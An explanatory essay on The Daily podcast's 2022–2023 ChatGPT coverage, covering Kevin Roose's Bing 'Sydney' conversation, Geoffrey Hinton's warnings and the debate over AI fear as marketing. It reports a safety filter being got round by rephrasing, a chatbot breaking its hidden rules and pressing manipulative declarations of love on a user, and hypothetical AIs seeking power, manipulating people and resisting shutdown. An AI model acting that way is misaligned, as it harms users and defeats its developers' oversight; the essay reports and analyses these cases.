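# How The Daily Covered ChatGPT in 2022–2023: AI Hype and AI Danger

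## The Daily, its Times guests and its first episodes on ChatGPT

The Daily is a news podcast that The New York Times has published every weekday since February 2017. In each episode, a host usually discusses one story with a Times journalist who has covered it. Between December 2022 and November 2023, the show devoted at least six episodes to ChatGPT, its rivals and the people who built them. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in conversational language, and the San Francisco company OpenAI released it in November 2022. It was the first product to bring a very wide public to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other material after learning patterns from large amounts of data.

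Technology companies promised that chatbots would change how people search, study and work. Critics dismissed much of this as AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do or will soon do that go beyond the evidence. At the same time, some prominent researchers warned that AI could do serious harm and pose an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Listeners to The Daily heard about these promises and warnings mainly from two Times journalists, Kevin Roose and Cade Metz.

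### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. OpenAI set those numbers by training the model on an enormous amount of text. At each training step, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI then trained the model further on sample answers written by people and on people's rankings of its replies, which made it better at following instructions. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". On an obscure subject, the same procedure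 can produce an equally fluent but false sentence, because it doesn't check the answer against verified facts.

The Guardian reported in a February 2023 newsletter that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and in return could use a more powerful version of the technology in its search engine, Bing. Google had announced a competing chatbot, Bard. Both products made elementary mistakes in their public demonstrations.

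### One story and one colleague

Michael Barbaro, the show's founding host, described how his team made an episode in an interview for Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2017). The staff met at about 10:15 a.m., picked one or two stories, and spent half an hour to two hours discussing how to tell them. Barbaro and a couple of producers then called the reporter. They waited until after that call to draft questions, since the reporter knew far more than they did. They tried to record between 1 and 4 p.m. and usually finished the show between 7 and 9 p.m.

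The conversation listeners hear isn't live or entirely spontaneous. The host has already talked the story through with the guest, and then asks what someone new to it would want to know. Nieman Lab called Barbaro, in effect, the voice of the Times's readers, more curious about why and how than about what and when. Barbaro credited Lisa Tobin, the executive producer, with the idea that The Daily explains something you had always wished someone would explain to you. Poynter (2017) reported that Tobin's first team came partly from narrative radio, with producers from Radiolab and NPR's *All Things Considered*.

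On a technical subject, this arrangement makes the show depend heavily on the guest. Barbaro said that he could never study up on every topic and did not have to, because "the reporters are the authorities on it". A host in that position can still insist on a plain answer. When one reporter ended a long reply with "So there's the question," Barbaro asked, "So what's the answer?" Such questions are useful, but they are not the same as having a second expert who thinks the guest is wrong. The guest is also a colleague, sometimes a friend, and Barbaro considered the warmth between them one of the show's strengths.

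Barbaro also said that the printed Times had a tradition of omniscience, while audio worked through intimacy and called for the curiosity, frailty and uncertainty of a human voice. This matters for the AI episodes because a reporter's astonishment or unease, which a news article would normally leave out, can become part of the story in audio.

Barbaro was describing the routine of 2017, and details may have changed by the time of ChatGPT, but the basic form had not. In an article about *The Headlines*, a companion show with three short items, Nieman Lab still described The Daily as typically covering one story in depth for about twenty minutes. The show's own description on Apple's podcast service also gives its length as twenty minutes. Episodes on AI could run much longer. The one of 16 December 2022 lasted 33 minutes, and the one of 30 May 2023 lasted 39.

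At a Barnard College event in September 2022, Sabrina Tavernise, by then the show's other host, said that listeners want "a complete thought" and want to finish an episode feeling that they have learned something. The staff's aim of giving listeners that was harder to meet when The Daily first covered ChatGPT, which had been public for barely two weeks.

### Hosts and guests

Before hosting the show, Barbaro reported for the Times on retail, then New York's city hall, then national politics. Tavernise, a national correspondent who had been reporting from Ukraine, became the second host in March 2022. The two hosted different episodes each week, according to Press Gazette's *New co-host at flagship New York Times podcast* (2022). Tavernise may therefore have hosted any given episode after that date, though most people associate The Daily with Barbaro.

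Roose's job as a technology columnist includes forming and defending opinions. Roose was the guest on three episodes of The Daily: *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* (2022), *The Online Search Wars* and its sequel, *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*. Roose also hosts *Hard Fork*, a Times podcast about technology, with the journalist Casey Newton. On 19 February 2023, the Times ran an episode of *Hard Fork* in The Daily's feed as *Sunday Special* (2023). It was the feed's third episode in five days in which Roose discussed Microsoft's chatbot.

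Metz, a news reporter who covers technology, was the guest on The New York Times' *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023), which features the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and on *Inside the Coup at OpenAI* (2023). In *Suspicion, Cheating and Bans* (2023), Stella Tan, a producer on The Daily, talked to teachers and students who were finishing their first semester with ChatGPT.

### How many people listened

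Published figures for The Daily's audience measure different things, but people often quote them interchangeably. A download is a request for an audio file, and a phone can make that request automatically even if its owner never plays the episode.

In autumn 2022 Barnard College put the show at over two million downloads a day. The Times's own count is consistent with that. By March 2022, Press Gazette reported, the paper had counted more than three billion downloads since launch. That is about 2.3 million for each of roughly 1,300 weekdays, although the total includes weekend episodes and late downloads of old ones. Press Gazette also reported an average of 110 million downloads a month in 2023, but that figure covers all of the Times's audio, and the paper published 2,300 recordings that year.

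Counts of listeners are older. The Times claimed 3.8 million unique listeners in August 2017, Nieman Lab reported. In November 2020 the company's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, spoke of four million listeners a day, according to Turvill's *How The Daily podcast is helping the New York Times drive advertising* (2020). Between those dates, Newman and Gallo (2019) gave two million "daily listens", which might mean either people or plays. The four million of 2020 and the two million of 2022 are in different units, so they don't show that half the audience left, though some of it may have after the first year of the pandemic. Earlier in 2020 Kopit Levien had cited an "average daily listenership" above 3.5 million, which RAIN News' *NY Times Q2 earnings* reported as 3.5 million downloads per episode.

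Survey rankings avoid that problem because they rest on what people remember hearing, though they don't show how many people listened to each show. Edison Research's *The Top 50 Most Listened To Podcasts in the U.S. Q3 2022* (2022) placed The Daily third in the United States, behind *The Joe Rogan Experience* and *Crime Junkie*. That ranking came out on 15 December 2022, one day before the first ChatGPT episode. The show was third again in Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. Q4 2022* (2023), which drew on 10,797 weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over between October 2022 and March 2023, a period that includes the December and February episodes.

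Newman (2023) reported in *Podcast audience insights* that The Daily led "by a wide margin" when American survey respondents named the news podcasts they used most. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as news. In the same survey, described in the Reuters Institute's *News podcasts* (2023), 19% of Americans used news podcasts, and podcast listeners across the countries surveyed tended to be younger, richer and better educated than other people. The Daily's audience was very large for a podcast, but it was not representative of the country.

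The printed paper's average weekday circulation in 2023 was about 279,000, according to The New York Times Company's *Form 10-K* (2024). Two million downloads come to about seven for every printed copy, though several people may read one copy. The company gives away part of its audio to gather a large audience, which it can sell to advertisers or turn into subscribers. All of these figures are for the show in general, so they don't establish how many people heard any particular episode about ChatGPT.

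### Six episodes and their notes

The Times publishes short notes with each episode that name the guest and list some background reading. The table draws on the titles and notes of six episodes. Only three of the episodes include an explicit question to the listener, so the last column gives the advertised subject for the others.

| Date | Title | Guest | Question or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart? | Kevin Roose | The question in the title |
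| 15 February 2023 | The Online Search Wars | Kevin Roose | Microsoft billed the new Bing as a reinvention of search: "How does that claim hold up?" |
| 16 or 17 February 2023 | The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast. | Kevin Roose | Subject: Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing's chatbot |
| 30 May 2023 | The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets | Cade Metz | Subject: how to contain AI's risks, and Hinton's warning about them |
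| 28 June 2023 | Suspicion, Cheating and Bans: A.I. Hits America's Schools | Stella Tan | Is ChatGPT a useful research tool or "an irresistible license to cheat"? |
| 22 November 2023 | Inside the Coup at OpenAI | Cade Metz | Subject: the five days that ended with Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive |

The second of the two February episodes came out on either Thursday the 16th or Friday the 17th. Roose held the conversation on the evening of Tuesday the 14th, and the first episode came out on Wednesday the 15th. The Daily is a weekday show, and by Sunday the 19th the Times was writing that Roose had stopped by "twice this week".

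None of the six sets of notes names the host. Shortform's *Inside the Coup at OpenAI*, a summary from an outside company, lists Barbaro as the host of the November episode. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak.

Titles and notes are good evidence of how the Times framed a subject for people deciding whether to listen, and here the wording changed within two months. In December The New York Times, in its own voice, called ChatGPT "a major breakthrough" that had put "extraordinary powers" in the hands of anyone with internet access. In February it attributed the large claim about Bing to Microsoft and asked whether the claim was true. The February wording treats a commercial promise more carefully, but two short texts are too few to establish a trend, and the December judgement may have been fair.

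In its reading list for the schools episode, The New York Times recommended a column arguing that ChatGPT's potential in education outweighs its risks. For the Hinton episode, it listed an article on how people could use AI to spread disinformation, a more immediate danger than extinction.

The titles and notes reveal little of what guests said. An episode with a question for a title may answer no. The notes alone don't show how many minutes went to a chatbot's errors and how many to its abilities, whether the host objected to anything, or whether an outside critic got a hearing. Only the notes for the second February episode include a direct quotation from the broadcast, a brief one in which Roose says of Bing's chatbot, "Something is not right."

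Any firm judgement about the balance of an episode has to start with the transcript, which the Times promises for every episode by the next workday. But only the recording preserves everything listeners heard. Barbaro told Nieman Lab that he instinctively affirms guests with small sounds, and that a host who laughs gives listeners permission to laugh. Whether a remark about dangerous machines came across as a joke or a warning may depend on such cues.

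## Kevin Roose's view: a real breakthrough that behaved in unsettling ways

In December 2022 Kevin Roose argued that ChatGPT had put a long-promised technology within everyone's reach. By late February he was also arguing that the companies behind such chatbots could not predict or explain some of the output. The notes for the December episode of The Daily include none of his answers, so the best evidence of his early views is two interviews he gave elsewhere: Crooked Media's *Reading the GPT Leaves* (2022), released the same day as the episode, and WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI* (2023), which aired on 19 January. He may have put things differently on The Daily.

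### ChatGPT as a breakthrough

The New York Times said in the episode notes that ChatGPT could write essays, television scripts and computer code, and answer maths questions. On WNYC, Roose gave a more modest explanation for the excitement. He said versions of the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, had existed for several years, but OpenAI had added a simple chat window, so people no longer needed to know how to program. Millions signed up within weeks. Roose said he had never seen a consumer product take off like it in almost 15 years as a technology columnist.

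That claim is about access, so ChatGPT's mistakes don't count against it. Roose also thought that general systems worked better than narrow ones. When Crooked Media's host, Brian Beutler, asked why society needed more than programs for single tasks such as transcription, Roose pointed to the customer service chatbots on airline websites, which soon run out of answers. A program that helps people with their problems has to handle language in general, and larger, more general models had proved better at that. He added that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had used the same type of model to predict the shapes of proteins, which could speed up the search for new drugs.

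When people sneered that a ChatGPT essay would earn only a B-minus in a college class, Roose accepted the grade but replied that the thing "was invented like a week ago". He told Crooked Media that people had failed to prepare for social media's success because they had dismissed it as a silly novelty. This is a good argument for judging a technology by its rate of improvement as well as its present faults. But the rate depends on the starting date you choose, and the "week ago" line is hard to reconcile with his later point that the technology was years old.

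Roose acknowledged ChatGPT's faults. On WNYC he explained that it can get simple sums wrong because it predicts words rather than calculating. The host mentioned that it had once ranked 47 above 64. A maths teacher called in to ask whether word problems were still safe from computers, and Roose told him not to count on that lasting.

Roose also did not promise that everyone would benefit. Technology usually makes people better off in the long run, he told Crooked Media, "but people don't live in the long run". In some cases factory workers in the Industrial Revolution waited about 50 years for real wage gains, while unionised American workers in the mid-20th century gained from automation almost immediately. He reported that some serious researchers believed AI might turn on humanity and that others thought the idea was overblown, but he took no side.

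The New York Times was already warning readers in its December newsletter, *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*, that it was difficult to control for all the possible behaviours of a technology in public use. The newsletter also included Roose's verdict that ChatGPT was the best chatbot ever released to the public, alongside Ian Bogost's argument in *The Atlantic* that it was less smart than people thought.

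### Two episodes in one week

Shortly before The Daily returned to the subject on 15 February 2023, Roose told readers that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He later told Next Big Idea Club that one of his tests had been to ask for electric bicycles that would fit in the boot of his car, and that Bing had managed it.

Michael Barbaro opened that episode sceptically, saying of Roose's reports, "That's a lot of breakthroughs, maybe one too many." He may have been partly teasing, but he was questioning his guest's enthusiasm, and the remark was well timed because Roose was about to change his mind. The quotation comes from a machine transcript of only the opening minutes, so it may contain small errors, and the transcript doesn't show how far Barbaro pressed the point.

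Roose had his long conversation with Bing's chatbot only hours before the first episode came out. If the show had recorded in the afternoon as usual, he recorded the first episode before that conversation and the second after it. The first was about whether a product was as good as its maker claimed. In the second, according to the notes from The New York Times, Roose said he didn't think Microsoft had meant to put what he had found into a search engine.

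### The conversation with Sydney

In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described two hours of typed messages with the chatbot, and the Times published the whole transcript. Later in the exchange, the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it.

Roose began by asking the chatbot about its name and its rules. It said there were no rules it wished it could change. He then asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide and repress. The chatbot summarised web results on Jung and expressed doubt that a "chat mode" had a shadow self, then speculated that it might be the part that wanted to see images or change the rules. Roose repeated those two wishes and asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". The famous lines, including "I want to be free" and "I want to be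 alive", appeared only after that request, and the chatbot prefaced them with a disclaimer: "this is not the real me. This is just an experiment."

Roose praised this answer as honest and vulnerable, then asked what destructive acts would satisfy the shadow self. A list appeared, then vanished, and a stock refusal took its place. He rephrased the question as a hypothetical, and this time the list stayed. It included deleting Bing's data, hacking websites and spreading misinformation. When he asked for something more extreme, the chatbot produced text about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. That text also disappeared, and the next reply was a request to change the subject. Roose asked the chatbot "as a friend" to keep going, and the response called him pushy and manipulative.

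In between, the chatbot named three people who had supposedly built it and told a story about one of them baking a cake with salt instead of sugar. Roose objected that he couldn't find the names on the companies' websites. The chatbot replied that these were not their real names.

The transcript shows a lead-up to the declaration of love, although Roose wrote that it came "out of nowhere". The chatbot ended one message by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it, and he answered that he trusted and liked it. The chatbot then offered him a secret, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone". The secret was that it was Sydney and was in love with him.

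Still, Roose hadn't asked for the chatbot's declarations of love, and he couldn't stop them. He tried to change the subject four times, but even its answers about films and programming languages came back to love. When he mentioned his marriage, the chatbot replied that he and his wife didn't love each other and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. No message explicitly told him to leave his wife, although "you need to be with me" comes close. When he asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot finally gave an ordinary, useful answer. Two messages later, after Roose remarked that it seemed to want to talk about something else, it returned to the subject of love.

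Roose acknowledged in his column that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone", that most people would ask it simpler things, and that it couldn't carry out any of the acts it described. He also wrote that Sydney was not sentient. But he had trouble sleeping that night, and he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with chatbots. He now worried more that chatbots would learn to persuade people to do harm.

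Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the exchange was "part of the learning process" and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott didn't know why Bing had declared its love, but suggested that the length and range of the conversation had contributed. Microsoft soon limited how long conversations could last. Roose told The Ringer that the cap was first about 11 responses, then five, before the company began to relax it. Bing also stopped answering questions about its feelings.

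An earlier complaint seems to weaken Scott's remark about the lab. Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that in November 2022 a user in India had posted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney on the company's support forum. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an earlier version of Sydney in India.

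### Why the words don't show wishes

The model behind Bing computed likely next words from the conversation so far, including Roose's messages, its own replies and instructions from Microsoft that users couldn't see. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, compared the result to a fictional character. The model predicts both sides of a dialogue, though the software lets it write only one. Once the character has confessed a secret love, text in which it cheerfully drops the subject becomes unlikely, so the infatuation continues.

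*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares a large language model to an improvising actor who accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it. Roose proposed a dark hidden self, and the chatbot played one. McGregor suspected that the safety system's refusals also went into the conversation history. If so, the model would have continued from them as though they were its own lines, which would explain its replies about feeling uncomfortable.

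The transcript supports this reading. Early on, the chatbot denied any wish to change its rules, and a few questions later it wrote "I want to break my rules." The text that Roose and the chatbot had added in between is enough to explain the reversal. The colleague with the salty cake came from the same process. Such declarations therefore can't settle whether a language model has inner states, though none of this proves that it has none.

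### Why they can still show a failure of control

A developer controls a chatbot to the extent that its output stays within the limits the developer set, whether or not the chatbot wants anything. The hidden instructions that McGregor reproduced included rules to be positive, to avoid controversial or off-topic replies and to keep the name Sydney secret, and the chatbot broke all of these. The safety filter removed some text only after Roose had seen it, and rephrasing a question got round it. The love messages are stronger evidence of lost control, because Roose was trying to steer the chatbot back towards normal behaviour and failed.

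McGregor argued that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of human speech online could explain every reply. Perhaps they can, but explanations that broad would fit almost any reply. They also come after the event, and Microsoft needed to know beforehand what the chatbot would say.

Roose's leading questions can't explain everything either, since other testers met hostility without asking any. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an exchange in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user for disagreeing. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reported that Bing compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. People share strange conversations far more than dull ones, so these cases don't show how common the problem was.

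Later research helps explain the episode. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three language models as they answered questions while playing up to 275 different roles. The activity varied mainly with how closely a role resembled a helpful assistant, with roles such as a consultant at one end of the scale and a ghost or a bard at the other. During conversations, programming and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end. Questions about the models' own nature and users' emotional disclosures moved them away from it, a change that researchers call persona drift. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding the internal activity within its normal range reduced harmful replies.

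Roose's questions about a shadow self fit this pattern closely, but Lu and colleagues didn't test Bing's model, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Drift can also occur without questions about hidden selves. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some of them during long programming sessions.

### The critics and Roose's replies

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, objected to anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or wishes. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* illustrated the objection with the Times's story that Bing's chatbot wanted to "be alive". Burrell thought talk of sentience distracted from the small group of people gaining money and power from AI.

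Roose usually replies that he never thought Sydney was sentient, which is true but only partly answers Burrell. The transcript's headline quoted the wish to be alive but left out the disclaimer before it. The episode notes presented the wish to be human as the chatbot's own words, without mentioning that it was answering questions about an imagined shadow self. Roose used similar language in a later column excerpted by Longreads, writing that chatbots "saw me as a threat". Schmidt offers a partial defence, since readers say Mr Darcy proposed marriage without believing he existed. But readers know *Pride and Prejudice* is a novel, and many people in February 2023 had never used a chatbot.

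The online publication Pirate Wires complained that Roose had explained nothing about how the system worked and had prompted the horror story he wanted. It concluded that "Bing worked." Roose did prompt the shadow-self passages, and the introduction to the transcript doesn't explain the system. But in his column he explains that these models predict the next words in a sequence, and suggests that his own questions may have set the tone. Pirate Wires had no good explanation for the love messages, and guessed that they were some kind of fail-safe. Microsoft didn't think Bing had worked. Jordi Ribas, one of its vice-presidents, wrote that very long chats could produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend", as Mollman reported.

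Roose accepted part of this criticism. He told Next Big Idea Club that one answer to his alarm was, in effect, "What did you expect?" But it troubled him that Microsoft couldn't tell him why the chatbot had behaved that way. AI didn't have to be sentient to be scary, he said, and he asked what such a chatbot might do to someone lonely, depressed or violent. The distressed-user conversation in Lu and colleagues' study suggests this worry was reasonable.

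Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, published in 2024, accused Roose of credulity. Albert Burneko wrote in it that Roose had thought Bing was in love with him, which Roose's column plainly contradicts. Burneko's main criticism is harder to rebut: Roose had watched OpenAI demonstrate a talking version of ChatGPT and treated the employees' affection for it as telling, although their job was to promote it. Burneko added that Roose had talked up cryptocurrency in the same way. Roose's quick endorsement of Bing, which he withdrew a week later, lends that complaint some support.

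In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (2024), Roose wrote that Microsoft had been right to rein Sydney in. But he thought the backlash had made chatbots bland and too ready to refuse requests, and he wanted companies to make them livelier without removing the safeguards. He said his column had changed the course of AI development, and that engineers at one company had made protecting his marriage a priority for their next release. The column's influence is hard to check, and Scott had told him before it appeared that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations.

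## Hinton's warning, nearer harms and the argument that fear is marketing

On 30 May 2023, The Daily devoted an episode to Geoffrey Hinton, whom many people call the godfather of AI. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a neural network, a mathematical system that learns skills by analysing data. It learned to recognise flowers, dogs and cars in photographs. Google paid $44 million for their company, and their work led to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Metz reported in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023) that Hinton had left Google at 75 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Part of him regretted his life's work, although he consoled himself that somebody else would have done it.

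In the episode notes, The New York Times called Hinton's warning one of the "sharpest and most urgent" in the debate. The notes don't quote him, but he made the same argument in several other interviews that month.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton started with what people might do with AI, including dangers that do not require a machine cleverer than a person. Anyone could use it to make convincing false text and pictures, and he told the Times that the average person would eventually "not be able to know what is true anymore", a remark Prakash quoted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023). In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he proposed treating unlabelled AI videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in prison for making one. He also feared that automation would enrich only the rich, but blamed this on how people organise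 society.

He then argued that such machines might arrive soon. For about 50 years he had expected to improve computers by making them more like brains. He changed his mind partly because a Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny. He also told Amanpour and Company that systems like ChatGPT had about a trillion adjustable connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the systems held thousands of times more general knowledge than any one person. Hinton thought this strongly suggested that they had a better way of learning. Digital systems can also pool what they learn. If 10,000 identical copies of a model each study different data, they can share the results by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second, while people exchange perhaps a few hundred bits a second by talking.

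The comparison of connections is weaker than it looks, because a language model may know more simply from training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The argument about copying doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on computers being able to copy numbers exactly, which brains can't do with their connections.

Hinton was less consistent about dates. In March he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be "20 years or less" away. By late May, in Allyn's *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, he thought AI might surpass a person's general intelligence in only five years.

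The last part of the argument is why a more intelligent system might take control, which Hinton explained to PBS in Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. If someone gives a capable AI a goal and lets it choose subgoals, as a traveller with a flight to catch might first order a taxi, it might seek power because having more control makes almost any goal easier to reach. This could happen even if nobody had asked it to seek power and its original goal was harmless. It wouldn't need a body, because it could manipulate people into acting for it. Hinton compared this manipulation to asking a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower, because the child doesn't realise that it could refuse both.

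Bennett asked whether this would require sentience. Hinton declined to discuss sentience, and the argument doesn't depend on it. At a conference Brown described in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton said that AI has no built-in drive to find food or stay alive. He worried that a system that can set subgoals would find control useful.

But whether a system pursues what would be useful to it depends on how much freedom developers give it, what its training discourages and whether anyone can stop it. Hinton didn't claim to know the outcome, and told Amanpour and Company that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic.

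Hinton hadn't signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He said AI was too useful for anyone to stop, and that if American researchers paused, Chinese ones would carry on. He wanted the share of money spent on controlling AI to rise from about 1% to about half. Yet he had also told the Times that companies shouldn't scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". The two positions are compatible if he thought a halt would be wise but didn't expect one, which is roughly what Brown reported him saying.

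Journalists sometimes treated Hinton's separate fears as one. Allyn played a clip of Hinton warning that machines "might get bad motives and take control", then told listeners that he meant something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. In his other interviews that month, Hinton carefully distinguished the two. A listener who heard only Allyn's version could reasonably have concluded that the talk of machines taking over was an exaggerated description of disinformation.

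### Metz on the extinction statement

On the day the Hinton episode came out, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* records that the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems also signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

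Cade Metz explained the statement soon afterwards in Fresh Air's *Flawed chatbot or threat to society?*, an interview with the public radio host Terry Gross. He was much more reserved than Hinton. "ChatGPT cannot destroy the world, period," he said, and he described the fears as "completely hypothetical and down the road". He asked listeners to consider who was speaking, because in his experience people in the technology industry tend to live in the future, and people in AI even more so. Some of them had believed in this danger when the technology was far simpler.

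Metz nevertheless explained the fear carefully. These systems learn behaviour that their makers don't expect, and companies were starting to connect them to other software so that they could act. His example was Auto-GPT, an early program that pursued goals such as making money, but worked badly. A much stronger successor might make the money illegally, or start a revolution in a country because it owned oil futures there. It might also resist being switched off, since it couldn't then reach its goal. Metz reminded Gross that no existing system could do this, and said he felt he had to repeat the point every day.

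Metz and Hinton therefore agreed about how the danger might arise and differed mainly about how close it was. Metz placed his examples in "the distant future" at about the time Hinton was talking about five years. But Metz also told Gross that systems that learn from data improve much faster than software that engineers write line by line, which makes it hard to say how far off "distant" is. "Hypothetical" was accurate in 2023, but it is also imprecise because it covers both likely and remote dangers.

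When asked why companies were racing while some of their own people urged caution, Metz said it was "because of money". He explained that Google had held back similar technology for years because of concerns about disinformation, bias and jobs, but changed course almost at once when ChatGPT's popularity threatened its search business.

### Schools and other nearer harms

Many critics thought the extinction statement drew attention to the wrong problems. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected their objections the next day. Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, said the signatories would never sign a similar document about harms that companies like OpenAI were already causing. Three years later, in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender similarly accused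 AI companies of drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

The Daily turned to one of these nearer effects on 28 June, when Stella Tan talked to teachers and students about ChatGPT. In the notes, The New York Times described an "anguished debate" in education. ChatGPT could already write essays, so teachers could no longer be sure who had written a good one, and honest students could be suspected of cheating. Unlike the risk of human extinction, this effect required no forecast, because Tan could ask people what had happened to them that semester. The reading list included an article about technology companies, universities and nonprofits offering schools free lessons on AI, so some of the firms behind the disruption were also helping to teach children how to think about it.

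None of this refutes Hinton, who agreed that misinformation, fraud and discrimination were important. He told Bennett and Cuevas that he wanted to add the danger of machines taking over to the list. He also thought governments could cooperate more easily on that danger, because no country wants it to happen, while some politicians benefit from fake videos.

The two concerns could still compete for airtime, research money and lawmakers' attention. Critics often assume they do, but *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* objected that these critics rarely offer evidence. The Daily's schedule is a small counterexample, since the schools episode came out four weeks after the one on Hinton.

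### Is the fear a form of marketing?

Some critics go further and argue that executives talk about catastrophe because it sells. Warning that a product might end civilisation implies that it is very powerful, so investors and customers may take the warning as a boast. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and noted that executives had since switched from warning about extinction to warning about the loss of office jobs.

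Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4's "system card", a document describing the model's training and failures that OpenAI voluntarily published when it released the model. The card included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce it. Whatever OpenAI's reason, the omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was.

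Journalists can supply this advertising without meaning to. In May 2024 the public radio programme *On the Media* broadcast Loewinger's *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*. Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter, told him that first-person accounts of trying a product give it free publicity, even when critical, because they present the product as totally new. The technology critic Paris Marx counted Roose's conversation with Sydney among these accounts. Loewinger asked whether a well-funded chatbot's outrageous output wasn't newsworthy in itself. Marx conceded that it could be, but thought reporters had to explain it properly to a public that barely knew the technology.

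A second accusation is that executives use fear to shape regulation. Loewinger played Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A month later, *Time* magazine revealed that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken the rules it was drafting. That autumn, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

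These two stories don't fit together easily, because the companies in Ng's account want strict rules that would hurt their smaller rivals, while OpenAI wanted lighter rules for itself in Europe. A company could want both, but then the evidence of hypocrisy is the lobbying, which would be just as hypocritical if the danger were real.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, gave the most developed version of the argument that fear is marketing. Tobacco companies fought regulation by calling for more research into harms that scientists had already found. AI companies, he argued, draw attention to future harms instead. A 2021 European Commission document didn't include societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, then praised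 the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

That sequence shows that the idea of extinction quickly reached top European politicians, but a company's ordinary complaints about cost could also explain the retreat on regulation. Kayser-Bril thought it unlikely that executives had secretly agreed on the strategy. He also pointed out that the nuclear industry had always played down its catastrophic risks. This slightly weakens his argument, because if frightening people were such good advertising, other dangerous industries would probably have tried it.

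The fear is also older than the products. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet recalls joining a community worried about AI in 2012 and working the next year at MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Metz had told Gross that the field in general had such worries before the products existed. Companies can exploit the fear, but they can't have invented it to sell chatbots.

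As If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* points out, whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Anyone can examine Hinton's argument about subgoals, whoever makes it. But when an executive describes the alarming abilities of an unreleased model, outsiders can't check, so the executive's interests are a good reason for doubt. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies' staff work with models the public hasn't seen and regard the danger as a plain reality, but people who watch the same companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on going faster hear "hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

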